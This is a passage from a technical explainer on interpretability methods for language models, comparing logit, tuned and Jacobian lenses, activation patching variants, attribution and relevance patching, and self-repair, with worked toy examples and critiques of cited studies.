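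The researchers applied the logit lens to resid_pre and resid_mid in each layer, and to the final state, on about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. At each point they subtracted the probability of the correct count from that of the answer the model eventually gave. They interpreted a widening gap as suppression of the correct answer:

| Sublayer | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, second-to-last layer | about 4% | negligible |
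| attention, last layer | about 9% | about 0.2% |
| MLP, last layer | about 8% | about 7.5% |

Reading predictions only after each whole block would have shown that both models' last layers widen the gap, but not that attention accounts for about half of the widening in Qwen and almost none of it in Llama. Comparing the states just before and after each sublayer attributes each change to the right component, however the change is interpreted.

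The term "suppression" is less well supported. Suppose the wrong count is always twice as likely as the correct one, and a late sublayer raises their total probability from 10% to 90% by making unrelated words less likely. The gap between the counts widens from 3 to 30 percentage points, but the correct count's own probability rises from 3% to 30%, and the logit difference between the counts stays the same. Datta and colleagues use the logit difference instead in their intervention experiments, which offer some support for the result in Qwen, where one head in the last layer consistently worked against the correct answer.

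The choice of normalization layer could also affect these figures. The paper describes passing each state through the normalization layer at its own position, whereas the standard lens uses the final normalization everywhere. These layers have different learned weights, so part of the change across a sublayer comes from switching weights, unless the software first folds them into neighbouring matrices, as TransformerLens can.

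Readings at resid_mid are also useful for studying properties other than token predictions. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) used effective rank to measure how the states at all the positions in a multiple-choice prompt vary together. Effective rank is high when the variation is spread over many directions and low when a few directions dominate. It falls to a minimum at some layer inside the network, which Eliasof calls the bottleneck, and then rises again.

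At the bottleneck, attention raised effective rank by an average of 5.4% (95% confidence interval 1.3% to 10.6%), and the MLP lowered it by an average of 6.6% (1.7% to 12.9%). Combining the two averages gives a net fall of about 1.6%, so measuring only before and after the whole block would have missed most of the change. The directions of both changes were the same for both models tested, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on all three datasets.

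The percentages are harder to interpret for Pythia because its blocks give both sublayers the same input. No component reads a state that contains the attention write but not the MLP write, so the analyst has to construct that state and could just as well add the MLP write first. Effective rank is not linear, so the other order could give different percentages.

### Comparing a state with a write

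The lens can be applied to any vector of the right dimension, including a single write, but normalizing a write on its own removes all information about its size. In the example, attention's write of (2, 0) has a reading of 1.414, and so would a write of (0.02, 0), which would barely affect the output. The reading therefore shows which tokens a write favours, but not how strongly it affects the output.

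Comparing a write's reading with the reading of the state it is added to is also a misleading measure of the write's effect. Suppose a sublayer adds (1, −1) to the state (3, 1). The write alone has a reading of 1.000, below the state's 1.342. But adding it gives (4, 0) and raises the reading to 1.414, because the write also cancels unrelated content.

This matters for a result about knowledge editing, which changes a stored fact by altering a model's weights. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao et al., 2025) studied edited models that give the new answer to an ordinary prompt but revert to the old one when the prompt begins with certain text. For example, a model edited to name Donald Trump as US president might answer "Joe Biden" if the prompt begins by asking whether Biden is the president.

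To find the source of the old answer, they applied the logit lens to the input and output of each MLP and of each attention layer's output matrix, W_O. The old answer was always less probable at an MLP's output than at its input. In some late attention layers, it was much more probable at the output of W_O than at its input. They inferred that late attention was probably responsible.

Neither comparison is between two residual stream states. The MLP's input comes from the stream, which holds everything added so far, while its output is a single write, so a lower reading at the output is expected even if the MLP supports the old answer. The input to W_O holds the combined results of the attention heads before W_O converts them into the stream's coordinates. There is no reason to expect the unembedding to give a meaningful reading there, so a rise across W_O is unsurprising. Both comparisons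 are therefore biased towards the researchers' conclusion. Their formula for the lens also omits normalization, and without it a write with a small norm gives nearly uniform probabilities whatever its direction.

Their follow-up experiments give better evidence. In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, they zeroed the heads whose own writes gave the old answer a probability above 10%. The old answer's probability in the model's output fell from 57% to 36%, and the new answer's rose from 16% to 21%, so these heads do contribute to the old answer. How much the MLPs contribute is still unknown, because the lens comparison cannot determine it.

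Comparing a state with a component's output is more informative when the question is where information is easiest to read. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) tested whether Mistral-7B's representations of demographic groups reflect the groups' real differences of opinion. Each group combined two attributes, such as an age range and a political party. Robbani correlated the distances between the groups' answers to Pew surveys with the distances between their vectors inside the model. Unlike the logit lens, this method involves no token predictions.

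For age and party, the best single attention head reached a correlation of 0.74, and the best residual stream state only 0.51. Some of that difference comes from choosing the best of 1,024 heads but only 33 states. When Robbani used separate data to choose and score locations for both, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.39. Heads still did better for five of the six pairs of attributes. Random projections of the state to a head's 128 dimensions did no better than the full state, so the heads' smaller size does not explain their advantage.

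Robbani's explanation is dilution, meaning that a pattern that is clear in one head can be hard to see in the total. This fits the results. Whole MLP outputs scored about as poorly as the states, but each is itself a sum over thousands of neurons. Comparing them with the best single head therefore does not show that attention as a whole represents these groups better than the MLPs do.

A clear pattern in an attention head may not affect the model's answer. Replacing the entire demographic identity in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error.

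### The tuned lens

The logit lens decodes every state with the same unembedding, so it works well only if early and late states represent predictions in the same way. Belrose and colleagues found that this often fails outside GPT-2. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token rather than a plausible next token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also consistently gave some tokens too much probability and others too little. Averaged over many texts, its predictions for most layers differed from the model's own average predictions by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, Pythia-160M differed from Pythia-12B by only 0.0068 bits.

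Such a bias leads to misplaced credit. If the lens gives a common word too low a probability at layer 10 on every text, some later sublayers must raise it on every text and will appear to supply evidence for that word each time.

Belrose and colleagues identify two causes. Later layers' writes do not average to zero, so a lens that replaces them with zero produces an unusual final state. The directions that carry most of the variation in the stream also drift from layer to layer. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix A and a learned vector b for each layer:

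```
TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A · h + b)
```

They trained A and b to make the reading match the model's final prediction as closely as possible, leaving the model unchanged. The resulting predictions were more accurate than the logit lens's in every model family they tested, and much less biased. They also found that directions that strongly influence the tuned lens tend to strongly influence the model.

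Training the tuned lens towards the final prediction is a drawback for attribution, because the lens learns to anticipate what later layers usually do and can credit an early layer with work that a later one performs. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report this effect in the company's Claude models. On a question that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. In the first third of the model, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b, which predicted typical outputs without using the state.

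If A and b differ before and after a sublayer, the two readings can differ even when the sublayer adds nothing. Using the same pair for both readings avoids this. It seems a reasonable approximation, because Belrose and colleagues found that a pair trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a modest loss of accuracy.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues also applies a matrix to the state, but derives it from the model's response to small changes and not from a match with its predictions. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each coordinate of the final state would move if each coordinate of an earlier state changed slightly. For layer l, the lens uses the average

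```
J_l = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)
lens(h) = softmax(Unembed(Norm(J_l · h)))
```

The average covers every position t, every position t′ from t onward, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. Averaging over prompts removes effects specific to one context and keeps the words that a state tends to make the model produce in general. Including later positions captures words that the model might use later. The logit lens is the special case where J_l is the identity matrix I, which leaves the state unchanged.

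At a single position, the derivative has two parts:

```
∂h_final(t) / ∂h_l(t) = I + Σ ∂(later write at t) / ∂h_l(t)
```

The identity term is the direct path through the residual stream, and the sum covers the responses of later attention layers and MLPs. At later positions only the responses remain, because information moves between positions only through attention. A Jacobian lens reading therefore includes indirect effects that DLA and the logit lens leave out, but only approximately. The lens treats the rest of the model as linear and uses the average response instead of the response on the current prompt.

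In the two-coordinate example, the approximation is exact. The MLP always adds a copy of the first coordinate to the second, so the matrix at resid_mid turns (3, 1) into (3, 4), the true final state. The reading there is already 0.849, so the MLP gets no credit for the copy. If attention's write does not depend on the state at this position, the matrix at resid_pre is the same and turns (1, 1) into (1, 2), giving a reading of 0.632. If attention also added (2, 0) on every prompt, a perfectly trained tuned lens could learn that constant and give a reading of 0.849 at resid_pre.

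| Method | Embedding | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLA | 0.283 | 0.566 | 0 |
| Logit lens | 1.000 | +0.342 | −0.493 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.632 | +0.216 | 0 |
| Tuned lens, constant attention write | 0.849 | 0 | 0 |

Each row adds up to the output of 0.849, apart from rounding. The logit lens counts the MLP's effect on the scale when it happens. The Jacobian lens subtracts that effect earlier, from the readings of the embedding and attention, because their writes cause it. The tuned lens credits a component only with what the lens could not have predicted from the state before that component.

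Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on six kinds of prompt in which the model had to work out a known concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the next token. The Jacobian lens found the concept most reliably on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two, including the kind with the Mars question, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last. Directions from the Jacobian lens also had larger effects in interventions. On the multi-step questions, removing them from the state changed the output about twice as much as removing directions from the other lenses.

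The order was nearly reversed when the lenses were used to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider its weaker prediction an advantage, since they want to see intermediate steps rather than early guesses at the output. All three lenses gave mostly noise in the first third of the model and agreed in the last few layers. The logit lens found much of the same content in the later layers where it works, and the researchers still call it very useful in practice.

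Several choices in the definition change what a reading includes. One variant holds attention patterns fixed when computing the derivatives, another counts only effects at the same position, and a third counts only effects at later positions. The variant used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 measures the effect on the state before the last block, because including that block sometimes added noise. Gurnee and colleagues found similar results across these variants. But for attribution, the same-position variant is closer to what the logit lens measures, while the later-position variant measures what a state contributes to the rest of the text.

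### A test on GPT-2

An independent test on two small GPT-2 models found no advantage for the Jacobian lens. It used 60 prompts and compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own top token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. At the remaining layer, the Jacobian lens did better by only one rank.

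The test first used a Jacobian lens fitted on only 30 sequences. Refitting the lens on 150 sequences for the smaller model did not change the outcome.

The small samples are one possible reason, but probably not the main one, since Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens beat the other two at finding intermediate concepts on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with as few as 10 prompts. The more important difference is that this test measured next-token prediction. Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens weakest on that task, so this part of the result agrees with theirs. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

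A second part of the test measured how well each lens predicted the tokens one to five places further on, and the logit lens again did better. In GPT-2 medium, its lead was larger for the more distant tokens than for the nearest one. One might have expected the opposite, since the Jacobian lens includes effects on later positions. However, the test did not measure how well either lens finds the concepts a model uses to work out an answer, which are not the same as the words that follow in a particular text.

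The evidence from larger models is more favourable, but it comes from the team that developed the method. Gurnee and colleagues repeated their key results on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one experiment, they swapped one intermediate concept for another along each lens's directions. At all three model sizes they tried, swaps using the Jacobian lens changed the model's answer to the one implied by the new concept substantially more often than swaps using the other lenses. They have released their code and a version for open models, so other researchers can run the same test outside the Claude family.

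## Activation patching: replacing a state or replacing a write

Unlike a lens, which only reads a state, activation patching changes the model's computation. An experimenter replaces one activation with its value from a run on another prompt, runs the rest of the model, and measures how much the output changes. The activation can be a state or a write, and the choice affects the result. In the two-coordinate example, restoring either state after the attention layer repairs the output completely, while restoring only the MLP's write makes the output worse.

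### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a typical experiment:

1. Choose a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but replace one activation with the stored value.
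4. Let every later component compute as usual, and record the output.
5. Repeat for each activation of interest.

Researchers often express the result as a share of the gap between the two runs:

```
score = (patched output − corrupted output) / (clean output − corrupted output)
```

A score of 0% means the replacement had no effect, and 100% means it fully restored the clean output. Scores can be negative or exceed 100%, and a high score can be misleading. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda considers two prompts with opposite answers, so the logit difference goes from −x to x. Setting every logit to zero would score 50%, even though the model would then have no preference between the answers.

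The corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that deal with who the person is. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it misses any component that makes the answer a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

### What each replacement carries

A replacement at one position affects all later blocks, but the five named points differ in what they bring from the clean run and in which component can respond first:

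| Replaced activation | What it brings from the clean run | First component that can respond |
|---|---|---|
| resid_pre | the embedding and all earlier writes | this block's attention |
| attn_out | this attention layer's write | this block's MLP |
| resid_mid | everything in resid_pre, plus the attention write | this block's MLP |
| mlp_out | this MLP's write | the next block's attention |
| resid_post | everything up to the end of this block | the next block's attention |

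A clean write doesn't include the earlier writes at its position, but it still depends on them because its component computed it from clean inputs. A clean attention write can also carry clean information from other positions whose states are still corrupted in the patched run.

Suppose that in the corrupted run of the two-coordinate example, attention writes (0, 0) instead of (2, 0). The MLP then copies a 1 instead of a 3, the final state is (1, 2), and the output falls from 0.849 to 0.632. Restoring each activation in turn gives:

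| Restored activation | Final state | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| resid_pre | (1, 2) | 0.632 | 0% |
| attn_out | (3, 4) | 0.849 | 100% |
| resid_mid | (3, 4) | 0.849 | 100% |
| mlp_out | (1, 4) | 0.343 | −134% |
| resid_post | (3, 4) | 0.849 | 100% |

Restoring resid_pre does nothing because patching explains only the difference between two runs, and the embedding is the same in both. The embedding can still contribute to the output, and DLA credits it with 0.283.

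The MLP's score is negative because its clean write lengthens the final state without the increase in the first coordinate that normally comes with it. The score is large in magnitude partly because the gap between the runs is only 0.216, while the output falls by 0.290.

Subtracting the scores of neighbouring states would instead credit attention with 100% and the MLP with 0%. The MLP would get 0% in any ordinary sequential block, because it computes its write at each position from resid_mid at that position alone. Restoring resid_mid therefore also restores the MLP's write and produces the same resid_post as restoring resid_post directly, so the two patches must have the same score.

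A graph of state-patching scores by depth can therefore change only across attention layers. These graphs are useful for showing when information arrives at a position, but they cannot show what an MLP does with it.

In a typical use of activation patching, Nanda ran GPT-2 small on the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store ..." and a corrupted prompt with "Mary" as the giver. In early layers, restoring the clean state had an effect only at the giver's name. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final token. Nanda notes that patching tracks where the information is, not what the model computes from it. Attention could have moved either the giver's name or the result of an earlier check of whether that name was repeated.

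### Splitting a total effect with path patching

The attention write's effect of +0.216 is a total effect, which includes the MLP's response. Path patching separates the routes by sending the clean activation to one chosen destination while every other component still receives the corrupted one.

To measure the direct route in the example, we restore attention's write but hold the MLP's write at its corrupted value of (0, 1). The final state is (3, 2) and the output is 1.177, so the direct effect is +0.544. When we then recompute the MLP, its write changes to (0, 3) and the output falls to 0.849, so the effect through the MLP is −0.328. The two effects add up to +0.216.

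The order of these steps matters because normalization makes the routes interact:

| Attention's write in the final sum | Attention's write in the MLP's input | Final state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| corrupted | corrupted | (1, 2) | 0.632 |
| clean | corrupted | (3, 2) | 1.177 |
| corrupted | clean | (1, 4) | 0.343 |
| clean | clean | (3, 4) | 0.849 |

Restoring the MLP's input first splits the same total differently, giving −0.290 through the MLP and then +0.506 directly. The +0.506 matches the earlier result of removing attention's write from the final state, because both calculations hold the MLP at its clean value. DLA gave 0.566 because it also holds the normalization scale constant. A reported direct effect is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher says what was held constant and at which value.

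Heimersheim and Nanda describe two circuits that ordinary patching cannot tell apart. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the effect. Path patching can distinguish them by testing the direct path from A to the output. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching whole states first, then smaller components, and individual paths last.

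### Restoring and breaking

The experiments so far have restored clean activations in a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Noising does the reverse, putting corrupted activations into a clean run to see which replacements break the behaviour. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back when everything else starts out corrupted, while noising tests whether the behaviour depends on that activation when everything else starts out clean.

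Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain the difference between restoring a component and breaking one. Suppose the model answers correctly only if components A and B both work. Restoring only one doesn't recover the answer, because the other is still corrupted, but breaking either one makes the answer wrong. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either one recovers the answer, but breaking only one leaves it correct. A backup component that takes over when another fails can also hide the effect of breaking the original.

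They also apply both tests to an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and an MLP neuron combines the two words to produce the answer. Breaking finds the head, the neuron and both embeddings. Of these, restoring finds only the neuron, whose clean output already reflects the clean head and embeddings. Anyone who ran only the restoring test might credit the answer to the MLP alone. Causal tracing, which researchers have used to locate factual recall, is also a restoring method.

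In the two-coordinate example, corrupting the MLP's write in the clean run raises the output from 0.849 to 1.177. The damage is −152% of the gap, which has the same sign as the restoring score of −134% but is larger in magnitude.

They diverged much more in a real model. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. On 71 pairs of investment prompts, corrupting the attention write of layer 24 did about 56% of the possible damage, 39 percentage points more than restoring the same write recovered.

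They call this difference a "redundancy gap" and interpret it as a sign that several components encode the same information. But redundant components would make the model hard to break and easy to restore. A component that is necessary but not sufficient looks more like part of an "and" circuit.

Imperfect replacements may also have lowered the restoring scores. The paper describes this experiment as patching all positions at once. Replacing the state exactly at every position would reproduce the clean run from that point on and score 100% at any layer, but restoring states had little effect up to layer 20 and approached 100% only by layer 24. The prompts in a pair can differ in length, and the researchers matched their positions by interpolation, which could explain why the early replacements failed.

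### What states show and writes do not

A second experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues used prompts of equal length. Each prompt named a goal, such as cooking a warm dinner for the family or becoming a top chef in the city, and asked whether it was short-term or long-term. The researchers restored activations in 160 pairs that the model had answered correctly.

At the final token, restoring resid_pre had no detectable effect on the logit difference up to layer 19. Recovery then rose to about 80% of the gap by layer 27 and approached 100% more slowly after that. Among individual writes, the main attention writes came from layers 21, 24, 26 and 30, and restoring any one of the last three recovered about a third of the gap. The best MLP write, in layer 27, recovered 13%.

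Restoring layer 24's write also changes what layers 26 and 30 produce, so part of its third overlaps with theirs. Layer 21 and several MLPs also had effects of their own, so the three thirds don't show that these three layers account for the whole effect.

The graph of state scores is also easy to misread by one layer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues name layer 22 as the largest single contributor because the score rose most between resid_pre in layer 21 and resid_pre in layer 22. But the writes between those two points come from layer 21. The large rises they list at layers 25 and 27 likewise belong to layers 24 and 26. After this correction, three of the largest rises are in the same layers as three of the four main attention writes.

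As the researchers restored progressively later states, the log-probability of the wrong answer fell almost to its clean value, an effect that no single write seemed to produce. Each of the main attention writes raised the correct answer's log-probability at least four times as much as it lowered the wrong answer's. The researchers suspected that late MLPs suppressed the wrong answer, but patching the MLP writes did not support this, because the effects were small and some went in the opposite direction. They concluded that the suppression builds up from many small contributions.

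The softmax function could produce much of this pattern without any component that suppresses the wrong answer. Suppose there are only two answers, and the correct one trails by 6 logits in the corrupted run and leads by 6 in the clean run. A write that restores a third of this 12-logit difference leaves the correct answer trailing by 2. This recovers 65% of the change in the correct answer's log-probability but only 2% of the change in the wrong one's. Three such writes would recover 100% of both. Each write patched alone would therefore seem only to promote the correct answer, even though the late states would seem to suppress the wrong one.

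Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found that the suppression took two to four more layers when the correct answer was "long". A general bias towards "short" could cause this delay in the same way, and the model answered "short" in all of its clear mistakes. Using the logit difference avoids both problems.

The position of a patch matters as well as its layer. When the researchers restored an MLP's writes at all 34 positions, layers 8 to 11 and layer 18 had some of the largest effects, though none of these layers had stood out at the final token. Patching layer 0 at all positions also scored very highly, but mainly because it put the words of the clean goal back into the prompt.

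### A large effect from a state and small effects from its writes

Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, compared states and writes by their effect on the model's choice of answer. Each prompt had a table matching four languages to symbols, then a passage in one of those languages, and the model had to give that language's symbol. Mazaheri copied in an activation from a run on a passage in another language, then measured how often the model chose the symbol for that other language in the current prompt's table. To rule out general confusion, Mazaheri subtracted the average rate at which the model chose the other wrong symbols.

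In layer 37 of Gemma 4 31B, copying the state had an effect of 17.0 percentage points. Copying the attention write had an effect of 2.0 points, as did copying the MLP write, and neither effect could be distinguished from zero. The state also contains the writes of all earlier layers, so most of its effect could come from before layer 37.

The contrast was greater in layer 40, at 0.547 for the state and 0.040 for the attention write. Mazaheri does not count the state result as evidence that the model received the other language, because accuracy on the original question had fallen below 16%. The concern is that a late patch may replace the whole computation. But accuracy must also fall when a patch successfully changes the answer, so low accuracy alone cannot show which happened.

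Copying several writes together still had much less effect than copying the state. In Qwen3.6-27B, Mazaheri copied all 14 attention and MLP writes from layers 36 to 42, which had an effect of 0.025. Copying the state at layer 42 had an effect of 0.425. Mazaheri suggests that writes copied together may be inconsistent with one another.

Because the residual stream is a sum, if the state comes from the end of layer 42, as is usual, the two interventions leave states at the patched positions that differ only in what was there before layer 36. That earlier content must therefore matter. But copying the state at layer 33 or earlier had no effect on the answer either, so the earlier content may work only in combination with the later writes.

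A separate test measured how long a language copied in at the final token persists through later layers. A copy made at layer 33 had left no trace by layers 46 to 51. About half the effect remained from a copy made at layer 36, and nearly all of it from one made at layer 39. Later layers can still read the original passage at other positions, so they may restore the original language at the final token. Mazaheri favours this explanation but did not test it by hiding the passage after the patch.

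Another comparison, at layer 39 of Qwen3.6-27B, gives a reason not to use a lens reading to measure a patch's effect on behaviour. Mazaheri copied the state, the attention write or the output of a single attention head in 80 pairs of prompts. The lens reading is the rank of the other language's name under the Jacobian lens, on a logarithmic scale. The behavioural effect is the change in the model's preference for the predicted symbol over the other wrong symbols.

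| Copied activation | Shift in the lens reading | Behavioural effect | New choices of the predicted symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| state | 1.83 | 2.56 | 29 of 80 |
| attention write | 1.68 | 0.44 | 1 of 80 |
| one head | 1.63 | 0.35 | 0 of 80 |

The shifts in the reading were within 12% of one another, but the behavioural effects differed by a factor of 7.4, possibly because copying the state also removes the original language's content from the patched positions, while copying a write leaves most of it in place. After a write is copied, the imported language can therefore rank highly under the lens while the original still determines the answer.

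Results for single heads also depended on the random pairing of prompts. In a task about tracking objects, Mazaheri tested 42 components with four random pairings of the same prompts. The number of significant components ranged from 15 to 23, but only 14 were significant every time. Ten of the 12 unstable results were for single heads. Results for whole states and whole attention layers were more stable.

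### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every activation tested. Attribution patching, which Nanda developed, estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as an activation changes:

```
estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient in the corrupted run
```

Attribution patching needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass to compute the gradients. For a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates that it would be about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position. Earlier work on explaining neural networks had used the same calculation. *Matryoshka attribution* equates it with "input times gradient" and with a one-step version of integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient over several points between the two values.

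The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate as the activation moves from one value to the other, which is reasonable for a small change but often wrong for a large one. In the example, the gradient estimate is that restoring attention's write will recover 234% of the gap, when it actually recovers 100%. If the clean write were (0.2, 0) instead of (2, 0), the estimate would be 13% too high.

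In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the method worked well for the outputs of heads and most layers, but badly for states and the first MLP. Because of normalization, the effect of a change depends on its size relative to the rest of the state. One head's output is a small part of the total, while patching a state replaces all of it. The first MLP is an exception among the writes because it acts much like an embedding. Changing a token replaces most of the MLP's output, and there may be no smooth path between the vectors for two different words.

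Rios-Sialer and colleagues also applied a gradient method to the investment prompts from their patching experiment. For states, the gradient scores levelled off at layers 17 to 20, while actual patching had little effect until after layer 20. For attention writes, both methods pointed to layers 21 to 24.

Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm did not reduce attribution patching's errors for states, though normalization had seemed the obvious cause. They compared attribution patching with activation patching on their GPT-2 small without LayerNorm, using 480 prompts from the names task and the states just before each block. The average improvement in error per layer, relative to a fine-tuned control model that kept its LayerNorm, was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. They suspect other nonlinear parts of the model, which would include the attention weights and the MLPs'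 activation functions. The test covered one small model and one task, so normalization could still be an important source of error elsewhere.

### Relevance patching

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, tried to correct the gradient by changing the rules of the backward pass while leaving the forward pass unchanged. Their method, relevance patching, treats every normalization scale as a constant. For an MLP's activation function, it replaces the slope at one point, which can be a poor guide to a large change, with the ratio of output to input. In models whose MLPs multiply two signals, it also halves the gradient through the product to avoid counting the same contribution twice. Relevance patching takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching.

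They tested both methods on 100 pairs of prompts from the names task and correlated the estimates with the results of activation patching. A correlation of 1 means that the estimates match the real effects up to a constant scale and offset. Each cell below gives attribution patching first and relevance patching second, for four of the eight models:

| Model | States | Attention writes | MLP writes |
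|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

Relevance patching did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The exception was attention writes in GPT-2 small, where both methods were already accurate. Attribution patching's very low correlation for that model's MLP writes is probably largely due to the first MLP, since Nanda found that the method worked well for the other MLPs.

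These results are compatible with those of Baroni and colleagues, who removed only the normalization, whereas relevance patching also changes how gradients pass through the MLPs. Jafari and colleagues applied their rules together, so the comparison does not show which rule helped most. They did not use a rule for attention weights, although one was available. The much weaker results for Qwen2 7B, the largest model they tested, suggest that the correction may not work as well in larger models, but one model is not enough to establish a trend.

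A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the estimates have the right size, or that every component gets a fair score. The two-coordinate example is a bad case for relevance patching, because its MLP affects the output only through the normalization scale:

| Restored write | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| attention | 100% | 234% | 585% |
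| MLP | −134% | −234% | 0% |

Relevance patching gives the MLP zero for the same reason that DLA does. If we instead use it to estimate the effect of breaking the clean run, its estimates match the DLA values exactly in size, at 0.566 for attention and zero for the MLP. The confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium also act through the final scale, so relevance patching could miss them too.

Nanda recommends using fast estimates to choose candidates, then checking the highest-scoring ones with real patches. In the example, this would correct attention's inflated score, but the MLP would score too low to be checked.

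## Later components that compensate for or erase earlier ones

When an experimenter ablates a component, later components compute from a changed state and can write something different that restores some of the lost contribution. This is called self-repair, and it means a component can have a large direct effect but almost no total effect. In erasure, a later component removes what an earlier one wrote even when nothing is ablated, so the two get direct logit attribution (DLA) scores of opposite sign.

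### A toy model of both mechanisms

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish the two mechanisms with a toy model. An early component contributes u to the output, a later one adds its own contribution, and the experimenter sets the early contribution to zero:

| | Later component, clean run | Later component, after ablation | Output, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
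| Erasure | −u | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | u | u and u |

Whether the later component erases the earlier one or backs it up, ablating the earlier one leaves the output unchanged and raises the later component's contribution by u. The mechanisms differ in the clean run, where an eraser has a negative contribution and a backup component has none. Many studies measure only the change after ablation, so the self-repair they report includes cases where an eraser has nothing left to erase.

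### Backup heads in the names task

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while tracing how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. They call this task indirect object identification. Their circuit for it contains 26 attention heads, and its main steps are:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before.
2. At the final token, other heads pick up this signal and steer later heads away from "John".
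3. Three "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

Two "negative name mover" heads also attend to the names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences about three unrelated people. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then used path patching on the ablated model and found other heads that now affected the output directly. They called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these behaved much like name movers, while the others behaved differently, for example by copying both names equally.

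Backup heads were only part of the explanation. *Copy Suppression* later attributed 39% of the self-repair in this task to the two negative heads. These heads, which are erasers in the toy model's terms, suppress a name that the language model is already predicting, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are gone.

Such redundancy also makes a circuit hard to validate. With everything else ablated, the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference, but a circuit can score well and still omit backup components. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit and model did behave alike when the removed heads were random sets or whole classes, but a targeted search found sets whose removal left them up to 3.09 logits apart, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56.

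### Ablating whole layers

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, had made GPT-2 robust to damage. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require dropout.

They used 1,209 factual prompts and ablated one attention layer or MLP at a time, replacing its output at the final token with its output on other prompts. They expected each ablation to lower the top token's logit by at least the layer's DLA, because the ablation might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

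Late MLPs normally lowered the top token's logit, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was ablated. This accounted for nearly all the compensation for ablations at layer 23 of 32, but later attention layers contributed more when the ablation was at an earlier layer.

### Single heads on ordinary text

These studies used narrow sets of prompts and removed several heads at once. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text. They define

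```
self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE
```

where Δlogit is the change in the correct next token's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own DLA. The logits are mean-centred. If a head contributed 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

They ran Pythia-1B and several other models on up to about a million tokens each. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text. Most heads contribute strongly to only a few predictions, so for each head they averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

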